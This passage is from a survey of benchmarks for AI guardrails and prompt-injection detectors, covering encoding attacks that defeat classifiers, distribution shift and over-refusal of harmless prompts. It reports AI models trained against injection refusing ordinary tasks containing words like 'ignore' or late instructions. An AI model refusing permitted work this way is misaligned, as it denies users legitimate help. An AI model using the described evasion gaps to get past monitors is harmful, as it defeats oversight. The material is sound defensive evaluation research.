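| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 47.5 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 | 49.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 | 47.3 |
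| WildGuard, 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 | 43.5 |
| PolyGuard, 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 4.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 | 46.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 48.4 |

Fourteen of the 18 guardrails did best on prompts and worst on traces. The gap is clearest for WildGuard, which scored 86.4% on prompts and 59.6% on traces. Most of these guardrails were trained on prompts and finished answers, which differ from traces, where a model may discuss a harmful request at length before refusing it.

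Of the ten types of attack, encoding lowered guardrails' scores the most. PolyGuard-8B, the best guardrail on prompts overall, fell from 91.2% to 4.6%. Octopus, an Alibaba guardrail, scored zero even though it was trained on S-Eval, the collection that supplied the unsafe prompts. The larger Llama Guard 3 scored highest on encoded prompts, at 55.0%.

The scores for encoded prompts are hard to interpret. The two ShieldGemma models have identical scores to two decimal places for prompts, traces and responses in both languages, as they would if both had flagged everything. If they did, only about 31% of the encoded prompts were labelled unsafe, which is odd for a set made up entirely of attacks. The models that labelled them may also have had trouble with the encoding. If 31% were labelled unsafe, a guardrail that flagged everything would score 47.3%. Hardly any guardrail did better, so a middling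 score doesn't show that a guardrail can recognise these attacks. Scores near zero are more informative, because they mean that a guardrail passed nearly everything labelled unsafe.

A larger model helped less on prompts than on longer text. The version of YuFeng-XGuard with 0.6 billion parameters scored 88.24% on prompts, and the version with eight billion scored 88.27% but needed about 13 times the computing. On traces, the larger version led by almost eight percentage points. An operator who screens only prompts might reasonably choose the smaller version. Wu and colleagues also compare two guardrails built on the same eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million examples, and YuFeng-XGuard, trained on 2.80 million. YuFeng-XGuard did better on traces and responses but no better on prompts, and they caution that differences in data quality and training method could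 explain the gap.

These guardrails are much less reliable at naming the category of risk or explaining their verdicts than at giving the basic verdict. PolyGuard-8B scored 91.2% at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones but only 16.6% at naming the category of risk. The best of the guardrails tested on categories, gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 62.3%. These category scores are too low for an operator to rely on when sending malware cases to one team and fraud cases to another. Three guardrail families also explain their verdicts. Wu and colleagues measured how far the words in these explanations overlapped with the passages that justified the label, and the best score was 14.9%. This measure probably understates the quality of the explanations, because a correct explanation in the guardrail's own words would score lower than one that quoted the passage.

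### The Artificial Analysis and Red Hat comparisons

Companies that benchmark or sell AI tools have published their own comparisons. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which ranks several of NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrails alongside other models. Artificial Analysis, which is known for ranking AI models, says it conducted the analysis independently. It published its prompts, so others can check whether the prompts favour any product.

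Artificial Analysis compared classifiers on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets: WildGuardTest (1,699), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). The classifiers included specialist guardrails, OpenAI's moderation service, and two general-purpose OpenAI models given only a short instruction to classify. Artificial Analysis scored prompts alone, leaving any space for an assistant's answer empty. The overall score is the simple average of the three datasets' F1 scores, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt.

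Artificial Analysis also measured delay on 450 prompts, sent one at a time to models running on its own hardware. This gives a fair idea of the minimum wait, but not of the wait in a busy service, where many requests compete for the same machine. OpenAI's moderation service ran on OpenAI's own systems, so its time isn't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis concludes that no guardrail is best for every purpose, because a children's service and a creative-writing tool can tolerate different errors. It therefore reports separately the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed, which is more useful to an operator than the average F1.

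Red Hat, a software company, has a more direct interest in the outcome of its test, because it supports some of the tools tested. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which Red Hat published on 2 October, compares the company's guardrails with Jev, a new type of model from TypeSafe AI, on safety performance, cost and delay. Red Hat also sells OpenShift AI, a platform for running AI applications. One of Cyril's co-authors wrote *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (Geada, 2026), a guide that helps Red Hat's customers set up NVIDIA's guardrail software to catch prompt injection.

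TypeSafe AI's Jev does not fit neatly into any of the three designs, though it resembles a live judge because it receives its question at the time of use. According to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, a program sends Jev a description of a situation and a question, and Jev returns only an answer and a confidence level. An operator could ask whether a message tries to obtain another customer's data, and block the message if Jev answers yes with more than 85% confidence. TypeSafe claims that Jev is more than 190 times faster and 445 times cheaper than leading models such as GPT-6 Astra. A small encoder is also vastly cheaper than Astra, so the comparison is of little use for judging Jev as a guardrail. Tom's Hardware adds that irrelevant information lowers Jev's accuracy and that Jev can respond to the literal wording of a question and miss its meaning.

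### Why the rankings disagree

The same guardrail can score well on one test and poorly on another. Qwen3Guard's smallest version scored 85.5% on TRACE's prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival guardrail, reports that the same model scored 65.1% on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 4 scored 51.3% on ToxicChat, and ShieldGemma's lowest score was 54.3%, on WildGuard's dataset.

Part of the explanation is that the tests count different things as positives. TRACE and the Artificial Analysis comparison mainly test for harmful content, whereas Prompt Guard 2 detects attempts to override instructions. An attack detector that flagged the bookshop customer's harmless jailbreak would be doing its job correctly, but a test of harmful content would count the flag as a false positive. Tests of harmful content also differ in what they count as harmful. Google designed ShieldGemma for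 four categories of harm, and TRACE scores it on nine. Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy for it that also goes beyond those four, so that result partly reflects how well ShieldGemma follows instructions written by someone else.

Tehabsim and colleagues checked the labels of two well-known collections of harmful requests by hand and found that the labels did not reliably indicate harm that someone could act on. They therefore treat their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, and make no claim about how many harmful answers a detector would prevent.

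Wrong benchmark labels may account for a large share of apparent guardrail errors, though developers have an incentive to think so. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guardrail disagreed with a benchmark, judging them against HaloGuard's own written policy. They attributed 731 cases, just over half, to wrong labels and 648 to real mistakes by the guardrail, and considered the other 41 controversial. Because they reviewed only disagreements, their corrections could raise the guardrail's score but never lower it. Cases where the guardrail and the benchmark made the same mistake still counted as successes.

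Thresholds also differ between detectors. Shire and Kim tuned the thresholds of the detectors they trained, but ran Prompt Guard 2 and other outside products at the default of 0.5. They acknowledge that this limits comparison between the two groups. The outside products might have done better with tuning, though an operator who installs one without adjusting it would get the default result. Sometimes a fair comparison isn't possible. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce MTK's original threshold because its published code lacked the procedure for choosing it.

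The tests also differ in their share of unsafe items, which affects F1. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones in every dataset. Its F1 would be 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic, and 0.92 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. A guardrail's average F1 therefore depends on which datasets the tester included.

Scores also depend on the type of harmless prompts in the test. All of TRACE's safe prompts come from ordinary conversations, whereas XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words, so a guardrail that reacts to vocabulary can do well on TRACE and badly on XSTest. Guardrails also usually do worse on datasets unrelated to their training data. Ai2 trained WildGuard on a companion set to WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets that Artificial Analysis used.

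Small differences in rank are often due to chance. TRACE has about 1,100 unsafe prompts, so a measured miss rate of 10% is uncertain by nearly two percentage points in either direction. Four of the guardrails had F1 scores between 88.2% and 88.5% on prompts, a gap too small to justify choosing one over another. *False Floors* (2026) examines a similar problem in ranking AI models by how well they resist 16 types of attack. It calculates that if all the models were equally good and each faced 139 prompts per attack, 99.2% of pairs would still swap places on at least one type of attack. It also found that replacing the model that judged the answers could change which model ranked safest.

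These choices make it easy for a vendor to find a test that its product wins. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that its own jailbreak detector beats Microsoft's Prompt Shields by 59 percentage points at the same false-positive rate. Matching the rates is good practice, but NeuralTrust also chose the data. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian came first. HaloGuard's developers put their guardrail ahead on another set of benchmarks, and Islam and colleagues do the same for ARBITER. All of these results could be accurate, since each comes from a different test. A first place in a vendor's table is therefore not evidence that the product will be reliable on a customer's traffic, especially since vendors probably don't publish tables in which their own product does badly.

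## Why do guardrails do worse on data unlike their training data?

Developers usually test a detector on examples from the same collections as its training data, but an operator's traffic comes from other sources. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. To estimate how much it worsens the detector's performance, a tester needs data from a source that was not used in training.

### Holding out a whole dataset

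In ordinary cross-validation, a developer shuffles all the labelled examples, splits them into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four and tests it on the fifth. The developer repeats this until every part has been the test set. The test examples are new to the classifier, but they come from the same datasets as the thousands it was trained on, with the same formatting and often the same authors.

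In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, compared this procedure with a harder one using 18 public datasets. Together they contain about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, indirect injections in emails and tool results, and attempts to extract a password from a model's instructions. The harmless items include office emails from the energy company Enron and ordinary questions to chat assistants.

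Leave-one-dataset-out testing works as follows:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a classifier on all the others.
3. Use it to score every item in the dataset set aside.
4. Start again with a new classifier and a different dataset, until every dataset has had its turn, and then pool the scores.

Fomin's main detector was an activation probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In cross-validation its AUC was 0.996, meaning that it ranked a harmless item above an attack in about 1 in 250 pairs. In the leave-one-dataset-out test its AUC was 0.912, or about 1 in 11 pairs. The drop was 8.0 percentage points for a probe on Google's Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 points for probes on two small Qwen models from Alibaba. All four probes had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores did not show that the Qwen probes would lose about twice as much as the others.

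The loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets. On SafeGuard, a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 97.9% when the training data included other items from the same dataset and 96.7% when it did not. On jayavibhav, another such mixture, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On the Enron emails, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. Those emails are all harmless, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two tests used different samples from each dataset, so the individual gaps are approximate.

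Knowing the type of attack doesn't help much in predicting how many attacks a probe will catch. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of direct requests for harmful help, but the probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when Fomin held each out of training in turn. Results also don't carry over from one guarded model to another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a dataset of poisoned tool results, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, probes at two layers caught 29% and 65%.

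The pooled AUC may exaggerate the loss somewhat. Each dataset is scored by a different classifier, so the calculation compares attacks scored by one classifier with harmless items scored by another. If one classifier gives high scores to everything, the pooled AUC falls even when that classifier ranks its own items well. This can't explain the whole loss, because the AUC within a single held-out dataset was as low as 0.655, on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. Duplicates had the opposite effect and made the held-out test slightly too easy, because 10.5% of the items, all of them harmless ones, were exact copies of items in another dataset.

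Guardrails usually do even worse when a whole type of attack is held out of training. When Fomin removed AdvBench and HarmBench from training at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The one exception was LLMail, a set of injections in emails. Accuracy on it rose by 9.9 points when he also removed the other two collections of indirect injections, so training on more attacks of the same nominal type can reduce accuracy.

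How well these figures apply to an operator depends on whether its traffic differs from the training data more or less than the 18 datasets differ from one another. The test also used a fixed set of items that nobody revised after seeing the detector's decisions, so, as Fomin points out, the results don't measure how well a detector would handle attackers who adapt.

### Learning where a text came from

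Fomin proposes that guardrails do worse on unfamiliar data because they partly learn to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets in his test (counting two similar password collections as one) contain only attacks or only harmless items. In these, any feature that identifies the dataset also shows whether an item is an attack.

The Enron result is a plausible example. When the training data includes the Enron emails, resembling an office email is good evidence that a text is harmless. If they are removed, most of the remaining emails contain planted instructions, so the same resemblance becomes evidence of an attack. A classifier that relied on that resemblance would start to flag ordinary emails.

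To check whether such clues exist, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each item came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the attack detector uses the same clues, because the datasets contain different kinds of attack, so even features that describe only the attack would help to tell them apart.

A second piece of evidence concerns individual features. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play. He then trained a probe on these features and compared each feature's weight before and after leaving out a dataset:

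r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> (w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub>).

Here w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is its weight when the probe trains without dataset i. If r<sub>j</sub> is near 1, the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. One feature's weight fell to 3% of its original value when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

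He counted a feature as unstable if r<sub>j</sub> was below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were unstable on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share for Llama from 14% to 56%. Six of Llama's 14 unstable features were clearly more active on attacks than on harmless text, so a developer who checked only that difference would have considered them good evidence of an attack.

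Removing the 14 unstable features only lowered the average AUC across the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features caused the gap, removing them should have had a larger effect. Other features apparently carry much the same information, and Fomin therefore does not claim that the unstable ones cause the gap.

He also tried seven standard remedies. He trained the classifier against a second model that predicted which dataset each example came from, removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified datasets, reweighted the training data in three ways, balanced attacks against harmless items, and (on Gemma) deleted the unstable features. These remedies changed overall held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. He didn't search the possible settings exhaustively, so better tuning might make some of them more effective.

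Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets gave the worst result, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets must therefore also contain information about attacks. Removing them raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. If the two kinds of information overlap in this way, a developer can't simply remove one and keep the other.

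Another approach is to collect data in which the dataset gives nothing away. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of web pages to train and test detectors for agents that browse the web. Each pair consists of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Topic, layout and source are therefore useless for telling attacks from harmless pages. Their detectors learn by minimising

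L = ½[BCE(f(x<sup>+</sup>), 1) + BCE(f(x<sup>−</sup>), 0)] + λ log(1 + e<sup>m − f(x<sup>+</sup>) + f(x<sup>−</sup>)</sup>),

where x<sup>+</sup> is the attacked page, x<sup>−</sup> is its clean copy and f is the detector's score before its conversion to a probability. BCE is the usual penalty for confident mistakes. The last term penalises the detector unless the attacked page outscores its copy by a comfortable margin, m, and λ sets how much this counts.

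The resulting text detector, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on the page's format. GPT-6 Astra with a prompt flagged 14% to 15%. But the detector's test pages came from the same production process as its training pages, an advantage Astra didn't have, so the comparison doesn't show how the detector would do on pages from elsewhere.

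A detector trained on these pairs could also learn to look for the one passage in a different style, because a language model rewrote the page around each injection to protect privacy but left the injection unchanged. Only a test on a separately built collection would settle whether this happens.

### Four detectors and a probe, by type of attack

Fomin also compared his Llama-3.1-8B probe with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. The table gives detection rates in per cent. Two columns show the probe with its threshold set to match the false-positive rate of one of the Meta products, and the last uses the default threshold of 0.5. The probe was never trained on the dataset it was scoring.

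| Type of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, matched | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, matched | Probe, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| Jailbreak | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 71.2 |
| Indirect injection | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 66.7 |
| Injection in tool results | Not tested | 24.3 | Not tested | 87.9 | 99.2 |
| Extraction of a password | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 79.2 |
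| Mixed datasets | 54.5 | Not given | 38.8 | Not given | 83.3 |
| **False-positive rate** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

At a false-positive rate of 3%, the probe beats Llama Guard on everything except direct harmful requests, which Meta trained Llama Guard to find. At 0.4%, the probe does worse than Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks, indirect injection and password extraction. Fomin claims in his introduction that the probe leads Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injection at matched false-positive rates, but his figures are 20.5% for the probe and 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2. An operator who can tolerate only four false flags per thousand harmless messages would get little from this probe on its own. Neither Llama Guard nor Prompt Guard 2 could process the tool descriptions in the tool-result attacks, so the probe can't be compared with them on those attacks.

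Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may not show that it can detect extraction attempts. Every password-extraction item begins with the same instruction to guard a secret password, and none of the harmless items do. A detector that reacted only to that instruction would flag every password-extraction item without recognising any of the extraction attempts.

The remaining two detectors in the comparison are small text encoders for prompt injection. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless items but caught only 8% of indirect injections. It caught none of the direct harmful requests, as expected of a prompt-injection encoder. Deepset's caught more than 96% of every type of attack but flagged 82.4% of harmless items. Fomin also tried a prompted judge, whose detection rate depended heavily on the wording of its prompt.

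An average false-positive rate also hides differences between sources. At the default threshold, the probe averaged 6.8%, but its rate was 0.4% on Dolly, a set of instructions and questions, 17.4% on Enron, and in between on three other collections. The threshold that gave the best F1 also varied widely, from 0.01 on two of the mixed datasets to 0.73 on jayavibhav. An operator with a new source of traffic would not know which threshold to use.

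### Public prompts and new ones

Guardrail developers can see the public benchmarks, so their training data may include those benchmarks or similar text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten fine-tuned guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 prompts written for the study. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the guardrails.

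| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 |

Young's illustrations contrast 91% accuracy on public prompts, which matches Qwen3Guard's score, with 24% on new ones, which matches Nemotron's. No guardrail in the study had both scores. The largest drop for a single guardrail was Qwen3Guard's, at 57 points.

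These figures are accuracies, not detection rates, and the two sets have different proportions of attacks. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. The published totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so the different proportions do not explain its drop in accuracy.

The mixture does undermine another of Young's conclusions. He praises Granite Guardian 3.2 for having the smallest gap, 6.5 points, and suggests that operators who expect new attacks might prefer it. But it scored lower on both sets than a detector that flagged everything, which would have scored 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones. Because Granite Guardian 3.2 was already poor on the public prompts, it had less accuracy to lose on the new ones.

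Readers could also dispute whether many of the new prompts are attacks. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. In another, a customer asks for a late refund because her grandmother has died. The study counts a guardrail as wrong if it lets either through. The annotators agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but that shows only that they applied the same standard. Young acknowledges that he may have favoured attacks he expected to work, and puts the margin of error for the new set at about eight points.

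Some of the errors came from how Young ran the guardrails. Nemotron replied to the prompt instead of labelling it in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. Young also ran five guardrails with seven different instruction templates. The accuracy of Google's small ShieldGemma ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the template, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. A guardrail can therefore be sensitive to unfamiliar templates as well as unfamiliar attacks. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy still fell sharply on new prompts, even though it was stable across templates.

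Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts but says he can't prove it. Liu had better evidence for one detector, PIGuard, because its developers published its training data, which included 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA test set. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a simulation of agents at work.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's instructions inside the results of simulated shop tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections whose wording it had seen and 55.8% of the others. The comparison is rough because only nine instructions were unseen, but there is no sign that familiar wording helped. Detection seems to depend on whether the whole input looks like the training inputs.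 Results for the Horizon-Labs detector support this. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on text from agents, and it did best on both agent benchmarks.

As a result, a ranking of detectors on one benchmark may be useless on another. Liu compared the order of the detectors on BIPIA and AgentDojo and found a Kendall's tau of 0.01, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

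Real attacks may also differ from benchmark attacks. Cisco Talos researchers saw no sophisticated encoding in the logs of real attackers' prompts that they studied for *Keep going bro, you've got this*, whereas TRACE has a category of encoded prompts.

### Other languages

For a guardrail trained mostly on English, text in another language is a large shift from the training data. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a report on a competing guardrail platform, gives results by language on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts. The table shows F1 in per cent.

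| Guardrail | English | Chinese | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 37.6 | 35.1 | 50.2 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 74.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.5 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 75.2 | 88.2 |

WildGuard has the highest score of the four in English and the lowest in Arabic. F1 is never lower than the smaller of precision and the detection rate, so WildGuard's precision or detection rate in Arabic was at most 17.3%. The scores of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were trained on many languages, vary much less, though both lose about 16 points in Indonesian. Llama Guard 4 does slightly better in Arabic than in English, but only because its English score is so low. RTP-LX tests for toxic content, so these scores don't directly measure how well the guardrails would detect attacks.

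The differences are smaller on PolyGuardPrompts, which contains about 29,000 prompt-and-answer pairs in 17 languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports F1 on prompts for each language, ranging from 84.1% to 88.9% for PolyGuard and from 85.7% to 89.8% for Qwen3Guard in its stricter mode. F1 differs more between prompts and answers than between these languages. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the best overall F1 among the guardrails it compared was 86.9% on prompts and 79.3% on answers. PolyGuard has an advantage on this test because its developers released the test set together with its training data.

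Multilingual test sets are commonly translated from English, as PolyGuardPrompts was. Alibaba made the Chinese test sets for *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by translating four English benchmarks with its own translation model. Translated prompts may lack the slang, spelling and local references of what people actually write, so a guardrail could do well on them and badly on real messages in the same language. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its guardrail scored 86.1% on both PolyGuardPrompts and the developers' own multilingual test, and presents this agreement as reassuring. Both tests consist of translations from English, so the matching scores are weaker evidence of how well the guardrail handles real messages than they appear.

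HaloGuard's developers also describe a shortcut like the one in the Enron example, in which a non-Latin script alone raises a text's unsafe score. They designed their multilingual data to remove it. A guardrail with this fault could have a good detection rate in Arabic or Korean and still be unusable in those languages, because it would flag so many harmless messages. Tests that use only unsafe prompts can't detect this problem, because they don't measure false positives. *SEALGuard* (2025), for instance, measured detection on 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, and found that the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 45% both in English and in the other languages.

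In Fomin's test, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.8% of a held-out set of multilingual jailbreaks. It isn't clear how much language contributed to the misses, since the probe did even worse on HarmBench, which is in English.

Studies of how often language models themselves refuse harmful requests, rather than how well separate detectors work, also show no consistent pattern across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which uses "guardrails" to mean such refusals, tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

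Attacks can also mix languages. In 24.4% of the page pairs that Chen and colleagues built, the injection shares no language with the page around it, most often because the injection is in English and the page isn't. A benchmark that translates each example whole would contain few such cases. However, a detector trained on these pairs might treat a switch into English as a sign of attack, and then flag harmless bilingual pages. The paired design doesn't prevent this, because removing the injection usually removes the change of language too.

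## Which harmless users and messages are flagged?

Many false positives occur because detectors learn which words, formats and topics are common in attacks, and honest people use them too. A harmless bilingual web page, for example, may resemble an attack only because it switches languages.

### Alarming words

Some harmless prompts sound alarming, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, which only means closing a program. Islam and colleagues tested ARBITER on 250 such prompts from XSTest, and it flagged 12 of them (4.8%).

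NotInject is a collection of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words that suggest prompt injection, such as "ignore" and "override". According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guardrail flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three. The number flagged rose from 0 to 4 for Qwen3Guard and from 1 to 3 for WildGuard, but these increases could be chance. The paper's own guardrail and ShieldGemma flagged none, though a smaller version of ShieldGemma raised many false alarms in TRACE.

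These comparisons don't show whether the words themselves cause the flags, because prompts with three trigger words may differ from the others in other ways. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested this by inserting a single word common in attacks into harmless inputs. Refusal rates rose by 40–50%, both in models trained to resist attacks and in separate guardrails. Matched control words had no such effect.

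### Writing about attacks

A librarian who writes a notice about scam emails may paste one in as an example. The pasted email has the same words as one sent by a fraudster, so a detector can tell them apart only from the surrounding text, which many detectors seem to use badly.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found this problem in language models trained to resist injected instructions. These models learn from examples similar to those used to train separate classifiers. Models trained with a method called StruQ refused 70–71% of harmless samples containing words such as "ignore", whatever the topic. One sample was a line of software documentation about ignoring spacing differences between two versions of a file. Models trained with a second method, SecAlign, refused only 3.3–6.7% of the general samples but 45–65% of those about security. SecAlign's training had included harmless security documentation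 labelled as safe, but this did not prevent the refusals. The test had only 61 samples, apparently about 30 of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

Shire and Kim also measured false alarms in detectors that screen messages before the main model receives them. One detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on an ordinary test flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so a typical business should expect a lower rate, though a security firm's messages might resemble the prompts more closely.

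Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three designs, training each of the two neural designs five times. No setting met their target of an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public security-related prompts. At their most favourable settings, the three designs still flagged about 23%, 24% and 28% of those prompts.

They then tried the common remedy of also training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false flags on test prompts written in the same style as the added ones, but most false flags on the public prompts remained. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. A developer who wrote both the extra training prompts and the test prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed, while real users' harmless messages were still being flagged. Shire and Kim did not test whether extra training prompts drawn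 from public collections would work better.

### Ordinary instructions and role-play

Shire and Kim found that structure resembling an injection contributed more to false flags than the source of the text did. For example, a school's letter about a museum trip might tell parents to disregard last week's timetable and reply by Friday. When a parent's AI assistant opens the letter, the detector receives a document that cancels an earlier instruction and gives a new one, much as an indirect injection does.

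A detector can wrongly flag many documents of one type. The simplest of Shire and Kim's detectors, which weighs the words in a text but ignores their order, flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, although it caught as many attacks there as elsewhere. This may be because legal writing is full of commands. Results from software tools may also be prone to false flags, since PIGuard wrongly flagged many of them.

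An instruction's position can also cause a harmless request to be refused. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* joined two harmless tasks in one input, as a user might when asking for a translation and then a summary. Models trained to resist injection often refused the second task more than half the time, and in some cases up to 90% of the time. They handled the same tasks correctly when each came alone. The training had apparently taught them to treat late instructions as attacks.

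Role-play causes another kind of false positive, because many jailbreaks assign the model a character. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks. The system wrongly matched a request that began "You are a software engineer mentoring interns" and asked for a simple debugging exercise. The stored prompt it matched tells the model to act as a "Coding Mentor" and help users with their code. The system also wrongly matched a prompt about a one-day tour of Rome with a stored request for a travel itinerary.

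Chang and colleagues attribute these errors to cautious matching. But the stored prompts in the printed extracts look harmless themselves, which suggests a simpler cause. The system collects its examples automatically from public datasets and nobody checks them by hand, so a mislabelled prompt can cause false flags on every harmless message that resembles it. A less cautious matching rule would reduce these errors but let through more real jailbreaks. Removing the mislabelled prompts would reduce the errors without letting through more jailbreaks.

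### What low false-positive rates show

Some recent studies report very few false positives. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, ran three guardrails on 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusal. Chang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts written by ChatGPT, including 100 role-play prompts. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested models similar to Jev on 75 ordinary questions and 50 hard ones, which were legitimate questions about security or programming that contained words such as "password" and "override".

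The table shows each detector's false positives and the share of attacks it caught. Each test used its own attacks, so detection rates can be compared only within a test.

| Test | Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, 8B | 33 of 1,805 (1.83%) | 61.3% |
| | GradSafe | 3 of 1,805 (0.17%) | 37.7% |
| | JBShield | 1 of 1,805 (0.06%) | 23.0% |
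| Chang and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% of 1,000 | 72.0% |
| | Prompt Guard | 0.6% of 1,000 | 53.5% |
| | GuardrailAgent | 1.6% of 1,000 | 93.9% |
| | OpenAI's moderation service | 2.2% of 1,000 | 39.6% |
| Delaunay | Tev1, 0.8B | 1 of 125 (0.8%) | 9.6% |
| | Tev1, 4B | 0 of 125 | 70.4% |
| | Clef, 27B | 0 of 125 | 95.2% |

JBShield flagged only one harmless prompt, but it also let through 77% of the attacks. Min and colleagues say that the low false-positive rates of JBShield and GradSafe reflect permissive rules and don't make them better guardrails. JBShield, for example, flags a prompt only when its separate measurements of harmful content and jailbreaking both exceed their thresholds. The main model gave harmful answers to 11.0% of attacks on average, both with no guardrail and with JBShield, because the attacks JBShield caught were ones the model would have refused anyway. With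 Llama Guard 3, the figure fell to 7.1%.

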